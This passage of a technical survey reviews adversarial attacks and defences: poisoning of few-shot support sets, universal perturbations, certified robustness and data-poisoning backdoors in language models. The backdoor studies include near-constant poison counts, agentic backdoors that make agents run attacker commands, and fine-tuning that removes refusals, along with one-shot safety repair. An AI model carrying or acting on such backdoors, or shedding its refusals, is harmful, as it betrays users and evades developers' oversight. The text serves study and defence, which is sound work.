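Here d contains a separate perturbation for each support image the attacker controls, and x\* is a set of query images. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, call this adversarial support poisoning. The attack doesn't change the encoder or its training, so it happens after the developers have released the model.

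The attacker solves the problem with PGD. The attacker adds random noise to the support images, lets the model learn the task from them, and measures its loss on a "seed" query set with known labels. The gradient of this loss is passed back through the classifier and g to the pixels of the support images. Each step changes all the altered images together, so they can push a prototype in the same direction. The attacker hopes the altered images also work on query images outside the seed set.

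For comparison, Oldewage and colleagues made ordinary adversarial examples from query images and put them into the support set under their correct labels. This "swap" attack takes less computation because its gradient does not have to pass through g. The distance example suggests that it might work because a cat image altered so that the model classifies it as a dog probably has features close to those of dogs, so labelling it a cat in the support set pulls the cat prototype towards them.

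In their main tests, they attacked Simple CNAPs, which compares query images with class prototypes and adjusts its encoder to each task. They altered 20% of the shots in every class by at most 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 of 255 grey levels. The table gives the model's accuracy when the attacker knew its weights.

| Images | No attack | Tailored, seed queries | Tailored, new queries | Swap, new queries |
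|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Sketches | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

In this setting, the tailored attack removed an average of about 70% of the model's accuracy on new queries, and the swap attack about 23%, across the nine datasets for which Oldewage and colleagues plot relative losses. The tailored attack also worked better on its seed queries than on new ones, as did the four-image perturbations of Zhao and colleagues. However, a support set in these tests could hold up to 500 images, so altering 20% of it could mean 100 images.

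### Why the tailored attack transfers poorly

The advantage disappears when the attacker has to build the attack on a substitute model. In one CIFAR-100 test, Oldewage and colleagues altered half of the support set with a budget of 0.3, which by their description of the scale is 30% of the brightness range. They then tested the same altered images on two models closely related to the substitute.

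| Victim | No attack | Tailored | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The substitute itself | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Same encoder, without the adjustment to each task | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Another encoder trained on the same data | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

Turning off one part of the encoder undid most of the damage. The damage also depended heavily on the share of images altered. When the attacker altered the whole support set, accuracy on the other encoder fell from 39.1% to 10.2% with the tailored attack and to 9.0% with the swap attack. When the attacker altered 20% of the set, accuracy fell only from 55.1% to 51.7% with the tailored attack and to 48.4% with the swap attack.

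One explanation is that the two models place the same images differently in feature space. To test this, Oldewage and colleagues had the victim label the support images and gave those labels to the substitute, much as Papernot and colleagues did with digits. Transfer improved, and the tailored attack lowered the other encoder's accuracy to 19.2%, but this was not significantly different from the 21.4% under the swap attack.

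They also suspected that the attack overfits to the substitute model or to the unaltered images around the altered one. An altered image's effect depends on the other images in its class, which another encoder may represent differently. Changing the unaltered images while computing the attack did not help, and neither did starting from a swap attack. Randomly switching off parts of the encoder's adjustment helped slightly, but not enough to separate the two attacks' results. The poor transfer therefore remains unexplained, and an attacker without the victim's weights gains nothing measurable from the method that needs more computation.

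On ImageNet with a budget of 0.1, the swap attack lowered the accuracy of the model it was made for by only 3 points, from 54.1% to 50.9%, but it lowered the other encoder's accuracy by 10 points. The experiments do not explain this difference.

### Universal perturbations for an unknown task

An attacker who cannot access the support set can still alter query images, and a universal perturbation lets them use the same change on every image instead of computing a new one each time. The methods described so far fit the perturbation to a finished classifier or to a known encoder. With a few-shot model, the attacker may download the encoder long before the victim chooses any classes, so there is no final classifier to attack yet.

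In *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested an existing method that, like Hayes and Danezis's, trains a generator network to produce the perturbation. Its published success rate on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers averages 89.4%. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, it reached 47.7% against a fine-tuned classifier and 66.5% against a meta-learned one. It could not attack distance-based models because they have no fixed output layer from which to compute a loss.

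Part of this drop comes from the smaller number of classes. A perturbation that makes a model give every image the same label produces 99.9% errors on a balanced task with 1,000 classes, but only 80% with five. The remaining gap is still wide, and Hu and colleagues attribute it to two differences between the attacker's situation and the victim's:

- **Task shift:** the attacker fits the perturbation to the 64-way classifier left over from training, while the victim uses small tasks with a new classifier each time.
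- **Semantic shift:** the victim's new classes differ from those the encoder learned from, and the attacker has neither set of images.

To test the task shift, they varied the victim's task from 5 to 64 ways and from 1 to 20 shots. The attack weakened as the task became less like the original one. Varying the number of ways is a doubtful test, because adding ways also raises the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer, to 98% at 64 ways. Their stepwise improvements to the attack are better evidence, because the victim's tasks stay the same throughout.

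The attacker first replaces the 64-way classifier with many small practice tasks made from a public "proxy" dataset. In each task, they train a linear classifier on a support set and update the perturbation on a query set. This handles the task shift without knowledge of the real task. The practice tasks only need to be roughly the right size, since attacks made with different numbers of ways and shots than the real task kept most of their strength.

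For the semantic shift, Hu and colleagues start from an earlier finding that an encoder pulls the features of unfamiliar images towards those of its own training data. This helps the attacker, who wants a perturbation suited to that data. Training a linear classifier on the proxy labels works against the pull, they argue, because it ties the perturbation to the proxy classes. They therefore use prototypes, which need labels only to decide which images to average. For a practice query x, the probability of class k is

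e^(s(x, k)) / (sum of e^(s(x, j)) over all classes j)

where s(x, k) is the cosine similarity between the features of x and the prototype of class k. The generator learns to make these probabilities wrong for the altered images.

| Classifier used to compute the perturbation | 1-shot success | 5-shot success |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64-way classifier | 65.1% | 61.7% |
| Linear classifier for each practice task | 70.9% | 68.9% |
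| The same, with the encoder's own training images | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Prototypes for each practice task | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| Prototypes, with a revised loss and softened labels | 81.6% | 79.0% |

The third row is a check, since a real attacker would not have those images. Prototypes on the proxy data did even better. The final rates are close to the 80% that a constant answer would give, so there may be little left to gain on five-way tasks.

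The advertised improvement of more than 16 points is the difference between the first and last rows. Against AdvEncoder, an earlier attack that also needs only the encoder, the gain across 12 one-shot comparisons ranged from almost zero to 16.5 points. Only the victim works with few examples. The attack needs plenty of data, and its proxy images in these tests came from the training part of CIFAR-FS, which has 64 classes of 600 images. The proxy images need not resemble the victim's, though. With Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the one-shot rate on the same model was still 76.3%. The perturbation budget was 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, as in most of the ImageNet experiments on universal perturbations.

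### Few-shot anomaly detection

Factories find defects with a related kind of model, the few-shot anomaly detector, which has a few pictures of a normal product and none of faults. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) attacks a detector that cuts each normal picture into small patches and stores the features that DINOv2, a public image encoder, computes for them. The detector scores a test patch by the distance between its features and the nearest stored ones, and a whole picture by the average of its highest 1% of patch scores.

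The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means normal pictures usually score higher than faulty ones.

The attacker alters only the test picture, but the nearest stored patch can switch with every small change, which makes the gradient noisy. Khan and Krawczyk therefore train a small network that takes a patch's features and predicts the distance to the nearest stored patch, then run 20 steps of PGD on its output. The attack raises the scores of normal patches and lowers those of faulty ones. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, the location of each fault, and 50 further normal pictures to train the small network, many more than the detector has.

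On MVTec-AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of product, a budget of 8/255 gave these results:

| AUROC for whole pictures | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.5% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| PGD attack | 20.8% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| PGD attack, with defence | 65.1% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 82.6% |

Using eight normal pictures instead of one raised the AUROC under attack by 2.7 points, about as much as it varied between random seeds. On two other benchmarks, it rose by 3 and 4 points but stayed below 35%. Storing more patches may not help much because the attacker changes the test picture itself. The extra patches may even give a faulty patch more normal neighbours to move towards.

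The defence improves with more shots. It scores several copies of the picture, each shifted by up to seven pixels, and takes the median score. The shifts disrupt the perturbation because the attack fits the fixed grid that the encoder cuts the picture into. A small network also moves altered features back towards clean ones. It learns from clean, noisy and attacked versions of the support pictures, so extra pictures give it more to learn from.

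An attacker who takes the defence into account lowered its four-shot AUROC on MVTec-AD from 76.2% to 67.1%. On MPDD, a benchmark of metal parts, its AUROC was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. PatchGuard, a detector trained adversarially on the full set of normal pictures, got 68.3% under ordinary PGD on MVTec-AD, below the four-shot defence's 76.2%, but it was ahead by 11 and 14 points on the two other benchmarks.

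### Detecting an altered support set

Developers can train few-shot models on attacked tasks, for example by adversarial querying, which alters the query images during training. A user who only downloads a model can instead check the support set. In *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who replaces every support image of one class so that the model mislabels most query images of that class, whatever the other classes are. At every step the attacker draws new query images and new competing classes, so that the attack does not depend on one task. The finished support set succeeded at very high rates on new tasks that included the class, but adding the same perturbations to other images of the class worked less well.

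Such images agree with one another unusually well. In Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, a prototypical network correctly labelled a held-out clean support image 68% of the time from the remaining ones, on a standard set of ImageNet pictures. With PGD-altered images the rate was 99.9%. High agreement alone does not give the attack away, because clean classes can be easy too. The detector tests whether the agreement survives a filter:

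1. Take one of the five support images of a class out and keep the other four.
2. Compute the class scores of the single image from the four.
3. Filter the four images and compute the scores again.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 1 and 0 before filtering and 4.8, 1.1 and 0.1 after. The absolute differences sum to 0.4, so the images are probably clean. If the scores go from 6, 1 and 0 to 2, 4 and 1, the sum is 8, which suggests an attack, because the filter has removed whatever made the images score as one class. The user can set the threshold without any examples of attacks, for instance by choosing a value that 5% of clean support sets exceed.

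The best filter was an autoencoder that learned to reproduce clean images together with their features. Its AUROC was between 94.2% and 99.9% across three classifiers and two datasets, against both PGD with a budget of 12 on the 0-to-255 scale and an attack that minimizes the Euclidean size of the change. A median filter also did well, but adding random noise was unreliable. Comparing only the predicted labels instead of the scores lowered the AUROC to as little as 32.6%, because the scores can shift a lot without changing the label.

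Detection got worse when the attacker altered only one of the five images, because the detector may set that image aside and never filter it. Tan and colleagues point out that the attack also does less damage in this case, and suggest averaging the score over all five ways of splitting the class. Oldewage and colleagues also altered 20% of the images in their tailored attack, so this case is realistic. The method cannot work with one shot, because a single image leaves nothing to compare. The attacks in these tests were made to fool only the classifier, so the detector's performance against an attacker who knows about the filter is unknown.

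### A proof that the label will not change

Detection can fail against unforeseen attacks. A certificate avoids this by proving that altering up to T support examples cannot change the label predicted for a given query image. *FCert* (2024) provides such certificates for few-shot classifiers. It measures the distances from the query to each class's support examples, drops the most extreme ones, and averages the rest.

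In the earlier example, the query image with feature 4 has distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the images of class A, and of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to those of class B. If the classifier drops the two smallest and two largest distances for each class, it compares 2 with 4 and chooses A. After the attacker changes the feature of one class A image from 2 to −10, the distances to class A are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 14. The middle distance is now 3, which is still below 4, so the classifier still chooses A under an attack that fooled the ordinary prototype classifier.

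The certificate has to cover every possible change. One altered image in class A can at most replace its smallest distance with a huge one, which raises the middle distance from 2 to 3. In class B, it can at most replace the largest distance with a tiny one, which lowers the middle distance from 4 to 3. Either way A remains closer, so one altered image cannot change the label. Two altered images in class A could raise its middle distance to 4, which would tie with class B, so the certificate covers only one. *FCert* also proves that its limit is tight, meaning that an attacker who alters one more example than the limit could change the label.

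Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, add the names of the classes. Their method, LeFCert, uses CLIP's paired encoders to compare pictures with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The class with the lowest score wins, and the score of class c is

trimmed sum of d(q, sᵢ) + λ · trimmed mean of d(sᵢ, t) · d(q, t)

where q is the query image, sᵢ the support images of the class, t its name, d the cosine distance, and λ the weight of the text. Their stated reason for the middle factor is that the text should count for more when the support images match it. The formula does the opposite, because the factor is a distance and shrinks when they match. A class whose images fit its name gets a smaller penalty, which may still be useful.

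Suppose the distances are sorted from smallest to largest and the same number is dropped from each end. Then T altered images can shift the remaining distances by at most T ranks, up or down. The paper's theorem states the opposite order, but its bounds hold only for this one. The label is certain if, however the T altered images are divided between the predicted class and one rival, the predicted class's highest possible score is below the rival's lowest.

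The guarantee allows the attacker to know everything and to change the chosen images or labels in any way, as long as every class keeps its K examples. It assumes that the encoders, the class names and the query image are untouched. It also promises only that the label is the same as with a clean support set, which may be the wrong label. Lai and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of query images that the model labels both correctly and with a certificate. These are the results for 5-way 10-shot tasks:

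| Dataset | Method | No poisoning | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | *FCert* | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | *FCert* | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | *FCert* | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Every method drops to zero at T = 5, when the attacker could control half the examples of a class. Each figure comes from 50 query images, five from each of ten tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is a single image. A larger test with 500 images supports the main comparison, with LeFCert certifying 90% and *FCert* 37% at T = 4 on CIFAR-FS. If the attacker must use one set of poisoned examples against all 500 images, as a real attacker must, the rate for LeFCert rises to 94%.

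The certificate can hold even when an attacker alters more than T images in total. In the 20% attack of Oldewage and colleagues, for example, the attacker alters two of the ten images in each of the five classes, or ten in all. A certificate for T = 4 still holds, because each comparison between the predicted class and a rival involves only the four altered images in those two classes.

Lai and colleagues also cover attackers who alter more images but only slightly. They make 1,000 noisy copies of each image, remove the noise with a diffusion model, and average the encoder's output over the copies, which limits how far a small change can move the features. This certified 48% of query images on Tiered-ImageNet at T = 7, where the other methods certified none. Running ten tasks took about an hour instead of five seconds. The guarantee covers only changes with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1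 per image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that length evenly over a 224-by-224 picture changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one grey level. Oldewage and colleagues, by comparison, let the attacker change each colour value of a support image by about 13 grey levels.

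## A small number of poisoned training samples

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters examples that a developer later trains on. What the model learns from them stays in its weights, so the effects aren't limited to one task, as they are when an attacker alters a support set. The attacker doesn't need access to the training code or the finished model.

A backdoor attack teaches the model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears, such as a patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text. Backdoors are hard to find by testing on ordinary inputs because the model behaves normally without the trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker must later get the trigger into an input. A triggerless attack skips this step and, in most published work, makes the model mislabel one particular unaltered image.

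### Poison as a percentage

Papers on poisoning have usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in image-classifier training sets of different sizes and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. They concluded that the percentage is not a useful basis for comparing attacks.

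The attacks themselves also turned out weaker than their inventors had reported. One of them, feature collision, does its damage with an image that carries a correct label. Let b be a photograph of a frog and t a photograph of an airplane that the attacker wants the classifier to call a frog. The attacker looks for the image x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features the network computes for x, and β sets how closely x must resemble the frog. The result is meant to look like a frog to a person, but its features lie next to the airplane's. Training on it teaches the network to label that region of feature space "frog", and the airplane falls in the same region.

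Schwarzschild and colleagues reran four attacks, two with triggers and two without, in roughly the original settings, and measured success rates of 69% to 92%. More typical training conditions cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and flipping the airplane photograph left to right cut it to 7%. In their common benchmark, the attacker may poison 500 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, before the network trains from scratch. Each of the four attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on this benchmark, and the better of two newer attacks succeeded 26% of the time.

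Part of this weakness comes from the rules, which require poisoned images to look natural, whereas someone who plants text on the web can write anything.

### 250 documents at every size

Language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of mostly public text. Earlier work on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, for example 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text.

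Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and the two smallest also on half and twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

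Every poisoned document started as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger, which is a nuisance but easy to detect automatically. Souly and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) · sum of log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. They let each model continue 300 unseen texts with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

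With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the older assumption of 0.1% of the training data, for models trained on the standard amount.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
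|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The title's "near-constant" is more accurate than "constant" because the threshold is only known to lie between 100 and 250 documents for both the smallest and the largest model. It could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grew almost 22-fold, without changing the pass-or-fail results. However, the curves recorded during training suggest that it rose little. With 500 documents in particular, models of all sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

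### Batches, timing and clean training

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from a checkpoint and mixed in poisoned samples that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Besides the attack success rate, they measured how often the model stayed in English on ordinary prompts and on prompts with a phrase that resembled the trigger.

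Souly and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them shared a batch. A model updates its weights once per batch, and the researchers conjecture that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Pythia uses batches of 1,024 samples, so 1,000 poisoned samples produce about two such updates if they make up half of each batch they appear in, but about ten if they make up a tenth. A few hundred documents scattered at random over Pythia's 143,000 batches would rarely share one, so an outside attacker does not need to control how they are spread.

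The amount of clean data the model had already seen made little difference. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on entirely poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches, or about 4,100 samples, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The two backdoors differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the conjecture about updates predicts that fully poisoned batches would take more samples.

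Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoor slowly. In one test near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took several times as long as the last. Poisoning had also made similar-looking phrases trigger the backdoor, but this effect disappeared much faster, which helps the attacker because these false alarms might have exposed the backdoor. Backdoors produced by other mixtures of poisoned and clean batches faded at different speeds. With three cases to compare, Souly and colleagues did not propose a rule relating the mixture to the speed.

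The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed, and experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

The pretraining experiments cover two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching languages. In a further test, the pretraining backdoors did not persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

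### Why clean data may fail to dilute the poison

A small regression shows how the count can matter more than the share. Suppose a model gives some behaviour the score a + b·z, where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. There are n poisoned examples with the trigger and a target score of 1, and m clean examples without the trigger and a target of 0. Training minimizes

n(a + b − 1)² + m·a² + λ(a² + b²)

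The last term penalizes large weights. As the number of clean examples, m, grows, a shrinks towards 0 and b approaches n/(n + λ), which does not depend on m. With λ = 10 and n = 40 poisoned examples, b is 0.79 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.80 with 100,000. The trigger never occurs in clean examples, so their loss terms do not depend on b.

This result depends on the penalty staying the same as the data grows. If λ rose a hundredfold to 1,000 along with the clean data, b would fall to 0.04, and the poisoned share of the data would matter again. Real networks are far more complicated, so the regression makes a near-constant number of poisoned samples plausible but doesn't explain it.

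With no clean data, b is only 0.44, because a and b always occur together and the regression divides the effect between them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, use a regression model of this kind to explain how clean examples can make a backdoor stronger. They trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the false label 7, plus correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they also included 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 in the training data, this rose to 60.5%. Without those clean images, the shapes of the digits predict the label 7 just as well as the patch does.

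The effect was larger in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

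The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with about 20,000 training examples, the success rate was 77% when 600 were poisoned and 8% when 100 were. Developers who test a suspicious file by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once they mix the file with the rest of their data.

### Tests of harder backdoors

*SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuning study, is the closest thing to a replication. It tests backdoors in the tool calls of AI agents, using 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and had no steady relationship with their share of the data. Near the threshold, the outcome varied with the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much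 narrower test of whether the threshold stays constant than the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, where the clean data varied a hundredfold.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained each one, using only clean data, to act as an agent that types commands into a computer. Javier Rando worked on both this study and the one by Souly and colleagues, so the two teams are not independent.

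The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests, and 10.5% when it was a rare string hidden in other text. Both rates rose with model size, and the file-path rate was 13.1% for the smallest model. These rates are higher than the success rate of a single attempt, because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. If each attempt worked 1% of the time, the measured rate would be 27.5%.

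The attack was much weaker at lower poisoning rates, which Hu and colleagues tested with the rare string on the largest model, using one seed. The success rate fell from 20.0% at 0.1% poison to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, but this slight rise is probably noise. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, but theirs were longer, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar, at about 420,000 tokens compared with 500,000. That amount reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study but rarely produced a working command after clean training in this one. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this harder backdoor stays constant as the data grows.

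Whether later training removes a backdoor seems to depend on what the backdoor does. *Agentic Backdoors* reports that preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, had almost no effect on its backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Both studies drew on the same public collection of preference data, which teaches models to give harmless answers. This data trained directly against the second backdoor, which undid refusals, and hardly covers typing commands, which the first backdoor involved. That may explain the different results, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

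*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against overinterpreting the figure of 250 poisoned documents. Producing gibberish is a much simpler backdoor behavior than stealing data on command, and the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was far smaller than the leading models.

Planted documents also have to reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of entering a training corpus after crawling and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 192,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The paper describes this as feasible with automated comments.

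Percentages remain a sensible measure of another harm, the general loss of quality when bad text enters the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is about C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share, C is a constant and the exponent a is not a whole number. A smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so moving the weights by an amount proportional to ε would raise it in proportion to ε², giving an exponent of 2. Halder and colleagues argue that rare, extreme examples in the data break this smoothness. They did not measure backdoors, and their poisoning rates were higher than those in backdoor studies.

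### Refusals after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals without a trigger. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier research which found that as few as ten harmful examples could compromise a well-trained model's safeguards. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) puts the number at 10 to 100 and notes that the model keeps its general abilities. The number is probably smaller than for pretraining backdoors because the model already knows how to answer and only has to stop refusing.

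Harmless data can do some of the same damage. When Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarize conversations, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 30.9%. Fine-tuning the original model on school mathematics raised the share to 7.6%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore can't rely on screening out harmful examples.

One kind of defence changes the fine-tuning itself. Goel and colleagues combine two losses:

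(1 − β) · task loss + β · drift

The drift term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Its weight β is β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s, where s is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how risky the current examples are. If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, a harmless batch puts 90% of the weight on learning the task, while a clearly harmful one puts most of it on staying close to the original model. The estimate comes from either another language model that grades the answers or a simple linear classifier applied to the model's internal state before it generates any text.

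After harmful fine-tuning, about 97% of harmful requests were answered across five models. The adaptive defence kept this share between 1.7% and 9.1%. A simpler defence, which limits how much the opening tokens of each answer can change, kept it between 4.3% and 14.0%, so much of the protection doesn't depend on estimating risk.

Defences of this sort can weaken as fine-tuning continues. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested four earlier ones on harmful data. With the best of them, Llama answered 4.6% of harmful requests at first and 26.4% after four times as much fine-tuning. They propose removing the part of each update that works against safety. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s a direction of length 1 along the gradient of a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests. If g · s is negative,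 a step that improves the task makes the model less safe. In the simplest case, with a single safety direction, the method replaces g with g − (g · s)s. For s = (1, 0) and g = (−3, 4), the result is (0, 4). Updating with this gradient still improves the task and, to a first approximation, no longer affects safety. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that they could estimate the safety direction from one example.

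### Repair with a single safety example

Zhang, He and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that has already been weakened, briefly fine-tuning it on one harmful request paired with a polite refusal. To choose the pair, they collected 256 candidates and looked for the one that would bring the model's answers to harmful requests back to those of the original model while keeping its answers on the customer's task unchanged. This search uses far more than one example, because it needs harmful data and task data as well as the candidates. But they used the same pair for all their main tests on open models, so a defender could reuse it without repeating the search.

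They tested the repair on 330 harmful requests from one public collection and 520 from another, neither of which overlapped with the candidates. Automated judges decided whether each answer was harmful and rated how harmful it was. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered, including in a test with a backdoor.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair | Backdoor, with trigger | After repair |
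|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 82.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 92.7% | 10.6% |

The repair returns each model to about its original rate of answering harmful requests, or slightly below it. Mistral answered nearly a quarter of these requests before the tampering, and still answers about a sixth after the repair. The repair also worked on the backdoored models, although the repair example did not contain the trigger. It worked even when the harmful training data had included the same request used in the repair, paired with a harmful answer.

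These models also kept the skills they had learned from fine-tuning. Their scores on writing database queries, solving mathematics problems and summarizing conversations fell by at most 0.3 points, and Llama-2's scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed. A model that had learned to refuse everything would have failed those tests. Testing the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder check.

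Adding more refusals barely improved safety and lowered the task scores. The content of the example mattered more. Llama-2 answered at most 0.3% of harmful requests when the example was a refusal of a general request to get around security, compared with 0.6% to 16.4% when it was a refusal on a specific subject. The test on GPT-4.1 used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

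Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by examining the gradient for a single refusal. They used singular values, as in the universal attacks on image classifiers, to measure how many directions the gradient matrix in each layer contains. The top 20 directions held 86% to 95% of the total squared singular values. This would be partly true of any short text, because each token adds only one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, and a refusal has few tokens. Stronger evidence comes from the average gradient over the whole safety set, whose main directions overlapped with those of a single general refusal by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means complete overlap. Different refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction, so one is enough to find it, much as a few dozen images are enough to find a direction that fools a classifier on many others.

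They also prove that, if the shape of the loss function meets certain conditions, the number of repair steps depends on how many directions matter and not on the number of parameters. Consistent with this, the repair took at most ten passes over the example for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and for models that had seen 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

Zhang, He and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the repair for future work. The repair also relies on the defender being the last to train the model. A company that hosts the model can ensure this, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can skip the repair or fine-tune the model again.

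## Demonstrations placed in a language model's prompt

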